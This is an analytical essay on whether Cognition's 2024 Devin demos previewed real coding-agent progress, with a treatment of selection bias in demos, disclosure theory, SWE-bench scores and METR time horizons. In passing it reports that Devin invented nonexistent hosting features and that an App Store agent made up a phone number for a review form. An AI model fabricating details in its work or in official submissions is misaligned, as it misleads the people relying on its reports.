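# Whether overstated AI agent demos foreshadowed real capability or misled forecasters

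## The Devin launch of 2024 and the two readings of it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually introduce them with demonstrations, or demos. A demo is a performance that the system's builder or seller has chosen, staged and published. People who forecast AI progress or assess its risks often see demos months before anyone outside the company can run the system, and they have to decide how much a video should change their estimates.

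The best-known disputed case is Devin, a programming system that the start-up Cognition launched on 12 March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Developers who examined the launch material or later used Devin reported that it did far less than Cognition had promised. Yet by 2026 similar systems did much of what the launch videos had shown. One can read the launch as an early glimpse of real progress, or as hype that happened to precede it.

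Devin is a coding agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out a programming task over many steps. The model writes a command, and the software around it, called the scaffold, executes the command in a shell (a window for typed instructions), a code editor or a web browser. The scaffold then feeds the result back to the model, which writes the next command, until the model marks the task as finished or time runs out. Unlike a plain chatbot, which leaves a person to run its code, an agent can run the code itself, read the error message and try again. Any of these many steps can go wrong, and an edited video of the process can leave out the ones that did.

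Viewers of a demo also cannot tell how many other runs the vendor discarded. A vendor-reported score is better in this respect because it gives the share of successes on a stated set of tasks, although nobody outside the company checked the count. In an independent test, an outside party controls the tasks, scoring and reporting. Cognition published demos and its own score for Devin in March 2024, and the best-known independent test appeared ten months later.

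### What Cognition announced

Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, announced Devin in a short blog post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), which presented seven demos. In one, Devin read a blog post about an image-generation technique and then ran it. In others, it built and deployed a small website, repaired the code that accompanies a programming book, and set up the training of a language model given only a link to a research repository. Two showed it working on reported bugs in open-source projects. The last showed a job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Wu wrote that Cognition had tried giving Devin real jobs there "and it could do those too!"

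Cognition's announcement, which Gergely quoted at length in *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* (2024), also said that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews from leading AI companies. Cognition did not state how many interviews or Upwork jobs Devin had attempted. The label was also grander than some of the text beneath it, where Wu described Devin as a "teammate" that would free human engineers for more interesting problems. Most people saw the label first, and the attention mattered a good deal to the company. It had been founded only the previous November, and before the end of the month *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation* (Mollman, 2024) reported that it was looking for investors at that valuation.

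Wu also said that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, against a previous best of 1.96%. Three days later, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explained how the company had arrived at Devin's score.

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is built from an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the code change that the project's developers made to resolve it. That change came with at least one unit test, a small program that checks whether a piece of code behaves as it should, which failed before the change and passed after it. The system under test receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the change, and it has to produce an edit. The benchmark's software applies the edit and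 runs the tests. The issue counts as resolved only if every test passes, with no partial credit.

One of Devin's failures shows how strict the scoring is. The issue was a request for a new option in all the dataset loaders of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Devin made the edit correctly in several of them but missed two, so it received no credit. At least one problem is also unfair to every system, because it requires an error message with exact wording that isn't in the issue. A system could pass it only by luck.

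Cognition drew 570 of the 2,294 problems at random, gave Devin 45 minutes for each with no human input, and counted 79 successes (13.9%). With a sample of that size, chance could shift the result by about three percentage points either way, too little to explain the gap from the 1.96% scored by Claude 2, Anthropic's language model. But Claude 2 had worked on files that a separate retrieval program picked for it, and it reached 4.80% when told exactly which files to edit. Devin could move through the whole project, run its code and correct its own mistakes, and Cognition granted that neither Claude 2 figure was strictly comparable. The sevenfold lead therefore combines whatever Cognition had achieved with the general advantage of an agent over a model that answers without trying anything out.

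The report has other strengths as evidence. Cognition discussed failures as well as successes, and acknowledged that the models inside Devin, like those it was compared with, had probably seen these popular projects in training. It also published its test software and Devin's edits, so outsiders could check whether the edits passed the tests. They could not run Devin themselves, because only selected users had access at that point.

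### Two outside checks

In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, published a frame-by-frame analysis of the Upwork video. The client in that job had asked for detailed instructions for running existing computer-vision models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, without the part about instructions, and told it to figure out the rest, according to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* (2024). Devin wrote and debugged code instead, and one of the errors it fixed was in a file it had created. Brown argued that the job needed hardly any new code because the repository's README already gave the commands. He did the work himself in 36 minutes, while Devin took six hours, according to ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*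 (2025). His verdict was less one-sided than its reputation. Tangermann, in *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* (2025), quotes him calling what Devin did "kind of impressive" and the company's statement that viewers could watch Devin get paid for work "just a lie". Because Brown worked from a published video, his analysis shows how far one run fell short of its caption but can't provide a success rate.

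*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025), published in January, describes a month-long trial at Answer.AI, an independent research and development lab. The staff gave Devin 20 tasks from their own work and recorded 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 inconclusive results. Devin completed its first task, moving data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, in about an hour with only a few minutes of human attention. When asked to put several applications into one deployment on a hosting service that does not allow this, it kept trying for over a day and invented features that the service does not have. All five attempts to modify an existing project failed. In one case, a staff member spent several hours on Devin's attempts, gave up, and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes. The team was most bothered that it could not predict which tasks would work,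 since tasks that resembled the early successes failed too. The sample is small and was not random. Even if it had been random, 3 successes in 20 would fit an underlying rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%. The staff also judged success by their own standards, and several tasks depended on the lab's in-house tools, which Devin handled badly. Still, Cognition had been improving Devin for months since the launch, so the version of March 2024 probably would not have done better.

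Cognition seems never to have answered either check directly. ITPro asked the company for comment and had received none when it published. The titles on Cognition's blog from March to December 2024 announce product updates and a general release on 10 December, and none reads like a response to Brown. The company's advice to customers, as reported by ITPro, was more modest than its launch. It recommended starting with small jobs such as simple bugs, and giving Devin tasks "that you know how to do yourself". Wu may also have come to describe Devin much more modestly than the original label did. An unsigned third-party summary of his 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, *Scott Wu on Devin and the Future of Software Engineering*, likens Devin at launch to a high-school computer science student, though the comparison may not be in his words. He told TechCrunch, in *Cognition's Scott Wu says AI coding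 agents shouldn't replace humans* (2026), that replacing human programmers had "never been our view".

### What the dispute was about

Critics mostly did not dispute Devin's score of 13.86%. Answer.AI's staff repeated it in their introduction without contesting it, and Brown's charge of lying concerned the description of a video. Critics objected to the Upwork job and the words "software engineer", neither of which came with a success rate over a known number of tasks.

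A reader who ignored the videos and took the score at face value would have found little surprising in the later tests. Gergely did roughly this in the month of the launch, pointing out that Devin had solved about one GitHub issue in seven, where he would expect a senior engineer to solve nearly all seven. He judged it a prototype still very much in progress. Devin later succeeded at 3 of Answer.AI's 20 tasks, or 15%. The closeness of the two figures means little, because the tasks were quite different and 20 is a small number. But Cognition's own data already showed on the first day that Devin failed most of the time, on the same page as the claim about real jobs.

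The two kinds of evidence were soon conflated. *Breakthrough in AI agents* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that linked to a longer commentary on Devin, included a summary generated by the language model Claude 3 Opus, with the claim that Devin could complete 13.8% of real-world coding tasks on Upwork. That figure was Devin's score on GitHub issues with automatic tests. The Upwork evidence was a single video, with no success rate. The summary therefore implied that Devin's success rate on paid work for real clients had been measured.

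A demo counts as overstated when the accompanying claims go beyond what the system did in the run shown, or what it did without help. By that standard, the Upwork video was overstated even if all the footage was genuine. Devin got a computer-vision model to run and compiled a report on the output, as Wu's caption described, but it did not deliver what the client had asked for, and the video did not show it being paid.

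### The preview reading and the noise reading

On the preview reading, the disputed demos were early evidence of capabilities that later became real. The claim that the capabilities became real looks strong, given how far coding agents have since advanced. But the reading also requires the demos to have been informative. Someone in March 2024 could have made a forecast from only the SWE-bench score and the general improvement of language models. If watching all seven videos would not have changed that forecast, the videos were not evidence of the later progress, and the preview reading is false however good the agents of 2026 are.

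The noise reading is that the disputed demos carried little information and made forecasts worse. Brown held an early form of it. On the podcast Changelog News, Santo (2024) quoted Brown's reasons for making the video: the company had lied about what Devin could do, many people had repeated the lie uncritically, and as a result non-technical people had come to believe that AI might soon replace programmers. This reading can also fail in two ways. If the videos showed something true and new about what an agent could do, they carried information even if the captions were wrong. And if forecasters discounted the videos or never considered them, the videos did not harm their forecasts. Brown was also talking about the general public, whose false beliefs are only indirect evidence about careful forecasters.

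Cognition's later success does not settle which reading is right, because a company's product can eventually do what the company falsely claimed at launch. TechCrunch reported in 2026 that Cognition had raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation, and called Devin arguably one of the most successful coding agents. That is evidence about the product and the market in 2026.

Both readings could also be partly true, and Answer.AI's account offers some support for each. Its staff wrote that the first success "felt like a glimpse into the future", but concluded a month later that excitement on social media has very little to do with usefulness. A demo might accurately show the type of work that agents will come to do, yet give a badly wrong impression of how soon or how reliably they will do it. It might inform an engineer who studies the screen and looks up the benchmark, but mislead someone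 who reads only the headline. The better reading may even differ between videos from the same launch. The demo in which Devin repaired a logarithm bug in sympy, an algebra library, used a problem from SWE-bench, so viewers could compare it with 570 scored attempts at similar problems, most of which had failed. For the Upwork job, viewers had only the video and Cognition's claims about it.

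## What a demonstration can and cannot show

Suppose that a company publishes a video of its coding agent repairing a bug, and that the footage is genuine. A viewer might take the video to show any of four things:

- The system repaired this bug once.
- It usually repairs bugs like this one.
- It would do as well on bugs that the company had not picked.
- It worked without human help.

The video proves only that the system repaired this bug once. To learn how often it succeeds, the viewer would need to know how many times the company tried. Judging how well it repairs other bugs would require tests on bugs that someone outside the company chose. The viewer would also need a complete log of the run to rule out human help, which could have come before the recording started or between cuts.

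### How many tries stand behind a success

Suppose a company makes k tries at a task and discards the failures. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the result of one try does not change the chances of the next, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The company therefore has at least one success to show with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A system that succeeds 14% of the time, about Devin's rate on SWE-bench, has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 tries and a 95% chance in 20. Even a system that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance in 100 tries. A team preparing a launch will naturally keep trying until something works, so it can end up with a success to show without being dishonest.

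Cost puts some limit on how many failed runs a company can discard before it shows a success. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. Development used only $25 of model time. They put the cost of a much larger project, in which the AI company Anthropic had agents write a C compiler, at about $20,000. Twenty tries would cost about $500 for the app and $400,000 for the compiler. These figures are rough because a company can abandon a failing run early, but a success at a long and expensive task probably has fewer discarded runs behind it.

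The assumption that tries are independent can fail when an agent repeats the same task. Suppose two agents both succeed on 14% of tries overall. An erratic agent has a 14% chance on every task, while a narrow agent always succeeds on 14% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If their makers each draw one task at random and try it 20 times, the erratic agent has a 95% chance of at least one success and the narrow agent only 14%. If they try 20 different tasks instead, both have a 95% chance. Once the narrow agent's maker has found a task that works, the agent can perform it live on stage every time. A live or repeated demo is therefore good evidence that a success wasn't luck, but it doesn't show that the task is representative.

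### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who test code-writing models use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. This measure makes sense when an automatic test can pick out the successful try, but less sense for an agent that issues refunds, because the agent gets only one try with each customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k tries succeed, in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline.

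A demo is a pass@k result, meaning at least one of k tries succeeded, but the viewer does not know k. Pass^k measures how often all k tries succeed. If tries are independent and every task has the same success rate p, pass^k is p^k. A system with a 14% success rate then has a pass@5 of 53% but a pass^5 of about one in 18,600. The two measures can be far apart even for a much better system. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of eight tries at a task. Those tries form 28 possible pairs. Both tries succeed in 10 pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 10/28, or 36%. At least one try succeeds in 25 pairs, so the estimate of pass@2 is 25/28, or 89%.

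On the shop tasks, Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single try, but only about 25% of the time on all eight of eight tries. The simple formula gives a much lower figure for eight tries, about 2% (0.61^8), because it ignores differences in difficulty between tasks. GPT-4o could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result that when tries share some hidden condition, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate would imply, and a large gap is a reason not to treat the tries as independent. For the same reason, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average success rate, is an upper limit on pass@k for repeated tries at one randomly drawn task.

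Most published scores do not distinguish erratic agents from agents that can do only a narrow set of tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that SWE-bench scores a single attempt per issue, so it does not measure reliability. Devin solved about one issue in seven. An agent that solves the same seventh of the issues every time could get that score, and so could one that might solve any issue but usually fails, though a customer would have very different experiences with them.

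Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how consistently AI agents perform when they repeat a task. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks: 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. For each task they took the share of successful runs, p, and calculated (2p − 1)^2. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A broader reliability score, which also covered changes in wording and the agents' confidence in their own answers, improved moderately on τ-bench over the 24 months and hardly at all on GAIA.

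The consistency figures can mislead, because an agent that always fails a task gets a perfect score. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from 1 to 0. Neither benchmark is mainly about programming, and each model ran in only one scaffold per benchmark. Still, the results show that even in 2026, seeing an agent do a task once was a poor guide to whether it would do the same task again.

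### How far a selected success should move an estimate

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The odds of the claim after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a viewer thinks a system is equally likely to be strong, with a 50% success rate on some type of task, or weak, with a 5% rate. The company announces in advance that it will make one attempt in public, and the attempt succeeds. A strong system is 10 times as likely to succeed as a weak one, so the viewer should now be 91% confident that the system is strong. Now suppose instead that the company makes 20 attempts in private and publishes the best. A strong system is almost certain to succeed at least once, but a weak one will also do so with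 probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The strong system is then only about 1.6 times as likely to produce a success, so the viewer should be 61% confident that the system is strong, even if the video is identical to one of the announced attempt.

| Tries made | Strong system has a success to show | Weak system has a success to show | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 4.3 |
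| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 1.0 |

The figure of 1.6 is close to a general limit. If the weaker system succeeds with probability p on each try, it has roughly a 63% chance of at least one success in 1/p tries (here 1/0.05, or 20). The stronger system's chance can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't be much above 1.6. As a rough rule, a demo is weak evidence that a system is better than some weak alternative if the company could have made enough tries for the alternative to succeed about once.

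Viewers usually don't know how many tries a company made, and averaging over the possibilities helps only a little. If one try and 20 tries seem equally likely, a strong system produces a video 75% of the time and a weak one about 35%, so the strong system is 2.2 times as likely to produce one. That ratio is much closer to the 1.6 for 20 tries than to the 10 for one try, because most videos of weak systems come from companies that tried 20 times.

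With 20 tries, nearly all the useful information comes from cases where every try fails. A strong system would fail all 20 about once in a million times, while a weak one would do so 36% of the time. Companies don't normally announce such a result, but anyone who knew that a company had tried 20 times and had nothing to show could be almost sure that its system was weak.

### When silence counts against a vendor

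Economists have a well-known argument that buyers should be able to infer something from what a seller leaves out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman with several pieces of information about a product of unknown quality. The salesman may conceal any of them but can't lie, perhaps because a product demonstration would expose him or because the law forbids false advertising. He wants to sell as much as possible, and the buyer knows this. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium (when each side acts in its own interest and correctly anticipates the other) the salesman discloses everything relevant. He credited Sanford Grossman, who also published a paper on the subject in 1981, with essentially the same argument.

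Suppose, for example, that five companies have agents with success rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and each can either prove its rate or stay silent. If all stay silent, buyers assume the average, 50%, so the companies at 70% and 90% do better by proving their rates. The average among the remaining three is 30%, so the company at 50% also gains by proving its rate. That leaves an average of 20%, so the company at 30% does the same. Only the worst company is still silent, and buyers can infer that its rate is 10%.

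A launch without a success rate doesn't necessarily mean the rate is bad. Milgrom said his result requires buyers to be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know", and someone watching a launch video can't. A start-up that publishes no success rate on freelance jobs may be hiding a low one, or it may never have measured it. Milgrom suggested modeling concealment by making the number of pieces of information random and unverifiable, which would cover an undisclosed number of tries, but he left that case for others to explore.

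The rule against lying also matters, because buyers cannot always check what a vendor shows them. A buyer can verify a product demonstration by attending and asking for another task. Buyers cannot do this with an edited video from a company that gives access only to selected users, and a caption about real jobs is even harder to verify. Disclosure probably works better for standard benchmarks, since every vendor can run the same test and a missing score is noticeable.

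Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of information. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item shown. A launch page with seven videos resembles this case, but the buyer's reasoning works only if he knows how much information the salesman had to choose from.

People also seem to be less suspicious than the theory requires. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information, and receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a similar imbalance in an experiment where one player selected data to win another's approval. The selectors behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it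 significantly. The participants in these experiments were not professional forecasters judging software, so forecasters' errors might be larger or smaller.

Some people who wrote about Devin started out suspicious. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, wrote in *Introducing Devin* in March 2024 that he assumed by default that all demos were "supremely cherry-picked". He made an exception for Devin, partly because the technology executive Patrick Collison had said it was impressive in practice, and partly because an outside user had posted a video of half an hour of work with it. User reports are worth looking for because they provide some evidence about runs the company did not stage. But Wu had thanked Collison for his support in the announcement's paragraph on funding, and Mowshowitz acknowledged that the user's video involved some selection, if only because people are more likely to publish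 a session that goes well.

### When the best result is worth more than a random one

Selected evidence can be at least as good as the same amount of random evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees one random result with an evaluator who sees the best of several. Each result is the true quality plus random noise, and the evaluator knows how many results there were to choose from.

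Whether an evaluator learns more from the best of several results than from a random one depends on how the noise is distributed. With normal (bell-shaped) noise, exceptionally high results are rare, and the best results from different batches tend to be close together. The best of 20 draws has only about half the spread of a single draw, so an evaluator who subtracts the expected inflation gets a more precise estimate than a random result would give. With exponential noise, where most results are near a floor and a few are far above it, the best of 20 has about a quarter more spread than a single draw, so the estimate is less precise.

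Let F(x) be the probability that the noise is below x. Additional tries help the evaluator if ln(−ln F(x)) is a concave function of x and harm the evaluator if it is convex. If it is a straight line, selection only shifts the results upward, which neither helps nor harms the evaluator. Di Tillio and colleagues apply the result to examinations such as the French agrégation, a competition for teaching posts in which candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. If the variation in performance meets the concavity condition, this choice gives the examiners more information than assigning a subject at random.

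In a model where the evaluator can't see how many tries the seller made, the evaluator can still work out the number in equilibrium from the costs and incentives, and discounts the result correctly. The extra tries fool nobody, but the seller has to make them anyway because everyone expects them. Someone watching a launch video would find this correction hard to make, because they may not know what a run costs or how long the team spent preparing.

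The theorem concerns results on a continuous scale, while a demo usually shows only that the agent succeeded, so the theorem does not apply directly to demos. If viewers can see only a success, they have no unusually high score to learn from, and more tries just make the vendor more likely to record one. But a vendor could report something closer to a scale, for example by listing 50 tasks in order of difficulty and naming the hardest one its agent completed. Readers would then have the best result from a known number of tries, which could be quite informative even though the vendor had every reason to present its best.

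### A first success at a hard task

A serious objection to discounting demos is that the first time any system does something difficult, the success is important news, however many failures came before it. Kapoor and colleagues defend small, expensive trials on this ground. They argue that measuring average performance requires large samples, but that the frontier is what an agent can do at its best, with enough resources and a person to clear away incidental obstacles. What is possible today only under favourable conditions may soon be common, and benchmarks with small budgets might miss it.

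Showing only the best of many attempts does little to weaken a demonstration as evidence that a system can do a task at all, but greatly weakens it as evidence of whether the system succeeds half the time or only occasionally. A single genuine success refutes the claim that a system could never do the task, however many tries it took. A success also helps distinguish a system that succeeds 5% of the time from one that succeeds 0.1% of the time. A success on a single attempt gives a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of the better system, and a success shown as the best of 20 attempts still gives about 32.

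The App Store trial shows that writing an app and getting it published was within reach of an agent in 2026, but not how often an agent would succeed. The agent had to write the app, sign it, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass the review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a phone number for the review form. Kapoor and colleagues agree that a one-off success may reveal little about a typical attempt, and recommend publishing a success rate for a given budget alongside the best case where possible.

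A demo counts as a first success only if the feat is new and the system did the task that the caption describes. Other systems had resolved a few SWE-bench issues before Devin, so a video of Devin resolving one could not be the first evidence that a language model could do it.

### How a demo comes to be overstated

The selection formula accounts for discarded tries, but a demo can be overstated in several other ways, some of which the formula handles badly or not at all.

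- The vendor chooses the task. If the staff try many tasks and publish the one that worked, the formula applies, with each task counting as a try. If they know from experience which tasks suit the system, they may need only one try. The success rate on the chosen task is then high, but it is not the rate on the type of work that viewers have in mind.
- The vendor changes the task, as Cognition did with the Upwork job. No adjustment for the number of tries can fix that. Rewording a task without changing its meaning is a milder case. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models were sensitive to such rewording, so a vendor who experiments with the wording is in effect making more tries, and the formula covers those.
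- A person helps, and the vendor does not mention it. This raises the success rate itself. Take a job of ten steps in which a weak agent has an 80% chance at each step and a strong one 95%. Without help, the weak agent finishes 11% of the time and the strong agent 60%, so one announced success gives a likelihood ratio of 5.6. If a person can quietly rescue the agent once, the rates rise to 38% and 91%, and the ratio falls to 2.4. Kapoor and colleagues allow human intervention in their own method, but they warn that poor documentation of it can make an agent appear more autonomous than it was.
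- The vendor edits out time or leaves out the cost. The success may be real, but viewers get a wrong idea of its practical value. Devin's Upwork job, for instance, took far longer than Brown needed. The App Store trial cost about $1,000 in total, and 97.5% of that went on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review, which an edited video would almost certainly omit. The formula does not cover this, because it counts a slow, expensive success the same as a quick, cheap one.
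- The vendor attaches a label that covers far more than the run. "Software engineer" is the name of an occupation, and a few completed tasks are a tiny part of it. Even if Cognition had published every run and made only one try at each task, the videos would not have supported the label. That would take a broad sample of the work software engineers do, chosen by someone other than the vendor, with the failures counted. The formula has nothing to say about this gap, since p is always the success rate on some particular set of tasks.

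## Whether coding agents came to do what the 2024 demos showed

When Cognition launched Devin, it made several claims that later agents met at very different times, if at all. Wu called Devin a software engineer and wrote that it could fix bugs in open-source projects, build and deploy apps, train AI models, complete freelance jobs and carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". By late 2026 the best agents fit some of these descriptions well, but no agent yet fits the rest.

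Wu mostly wrote that Devin "can" do these things, which is true if it succeeded once, but most readers would have expected more. A more useful test is whether any system, not just Devin, succeeds on at least half of a set of similar tasks that nobody picked for a demo. Half is an arbitrary threshold, and an agent that fails half the time is useless for some jobs, but much of the published evidence is easy to compare with that threshold.

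### Fixing bugs in open-source projects

Devin was well short of that bar in March 2024, with a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench. In a side experiment, Cognition gave Devin the final unit tests along with the issue, so that it could run the tests that would decide its score. The success rate on 100 sampled problems rose only to 23%. Vague issues and unexpected requirements therefore explain some of Devin's failures, but most of the time it couldn't write a working fix even when it had the tests.

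An open-source system came close to Devin's score that spring. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a small set of commands for searching and editing files, and the model resolved 12.5% of the full benchmark.

Most later scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Software developers had screened out problems with vague descriptions or unfair tests, so the remaining ones are easier to pass. With the best scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the Verified problems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). If Devin had gained in the same proportion, it would have scored about 29%. A chart that runs from 13.86% to the 80.9% of late 2025 would then exaggerate the proportional improvement by about a factor of two.

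| Task set | Date | System | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, sample of 570 | March 2024 | Devin | 13.86% | Cognition (vendor) |
| Original, all 2,294 | Spring 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | Its academic developers |
| Verified | August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI (vendor) |
| Verified | Late 2024 | Amazon Q Developer Agent | 55.0% | Amazon (vendor) |
| Verified | December 2024 | o3 | 71.7% | OpenAI (vendor) |
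| Verified | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Anthropic (vendor) |

Scores on a third version, SWE-bench Lite, rose from 0.33% in October 2023 to 55% at the start of 2025, according to *Hands-on Experience with Devin*, a Stanford researcher's account of using the product.

All the scores in the table came from the teams that built the systems, although the problems and tests are public. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has run its own tests of many models on the Verified set. At least one model has solved each of 87% of the problems, which makes that figure a kind of pass@k. It makes scores around 80% believable, though it doesn't confirm any single score. Gains above that level are harder to interpret, partly because 5 to 10% of the problems are probably faulty.

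Agents therefore passed the halfway mark by the end of 2024, nine months after Devin's launch. The best of those scores came from o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 but didn't release until April 2025. Even so, this was the first of the launch claims to come true, and it was the one for which Cognition had published a success rate.

### Longer tasks

Wu's phrase about thousands of decisions is hard to test directly because benchmarks don't count an agent's decisions. The nearest substitute is the length of task an agent can complete. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures this in human working time and calls the result a time horizon. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

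METR first establishes how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no successful time for a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates one. An agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR's January 2026 version of the task suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

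METR then fits a curve for the probability p that the agent succeeds at a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

METR first published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.58, which would give the model about a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task. It would fail fairly often at tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon and sometimes complete much longer ones.

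An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR re-estimated its series with more long tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The table combines those estimates with later ones. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder.

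| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
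| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to METR's series) | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The estimates for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026. Its software had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too flat. For strong models, this error raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) estimated that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

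Estimates near the top of the range also depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which it had not actually done, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on those tasks, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

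METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for an AI system by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 systems on 228 tasks without that assumption. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lee puts the horizon of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, at 40 minutes, so much of the apparent progress in 2024, the year Devin launched, may have come in the range where longer tasks are barely harder. The improvement from 2025 onward looks more impressive by comparison.

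The models available when Devin launched had time horizons of a few minutes. METR has not published a horizon for Devin. Devin's scaffold may have lengthened the underlying model's horizon somewhat, but reaching tasks of several hours would have required a very large increase. GPT-5 reached about three and a half hours in August 2025, 17 months after the launch. In February 2026, 23 months after the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 became the first model with an estimate well above a working day, although the lower bound of its confidence interval is only five hours. Its horizon at 80% reliability was little more than an hour.

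In a note METR (2026) published in January, a researcher who had worked on the original paper cautioned that a horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The figures apply to software and research tasks with clear instructions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen.

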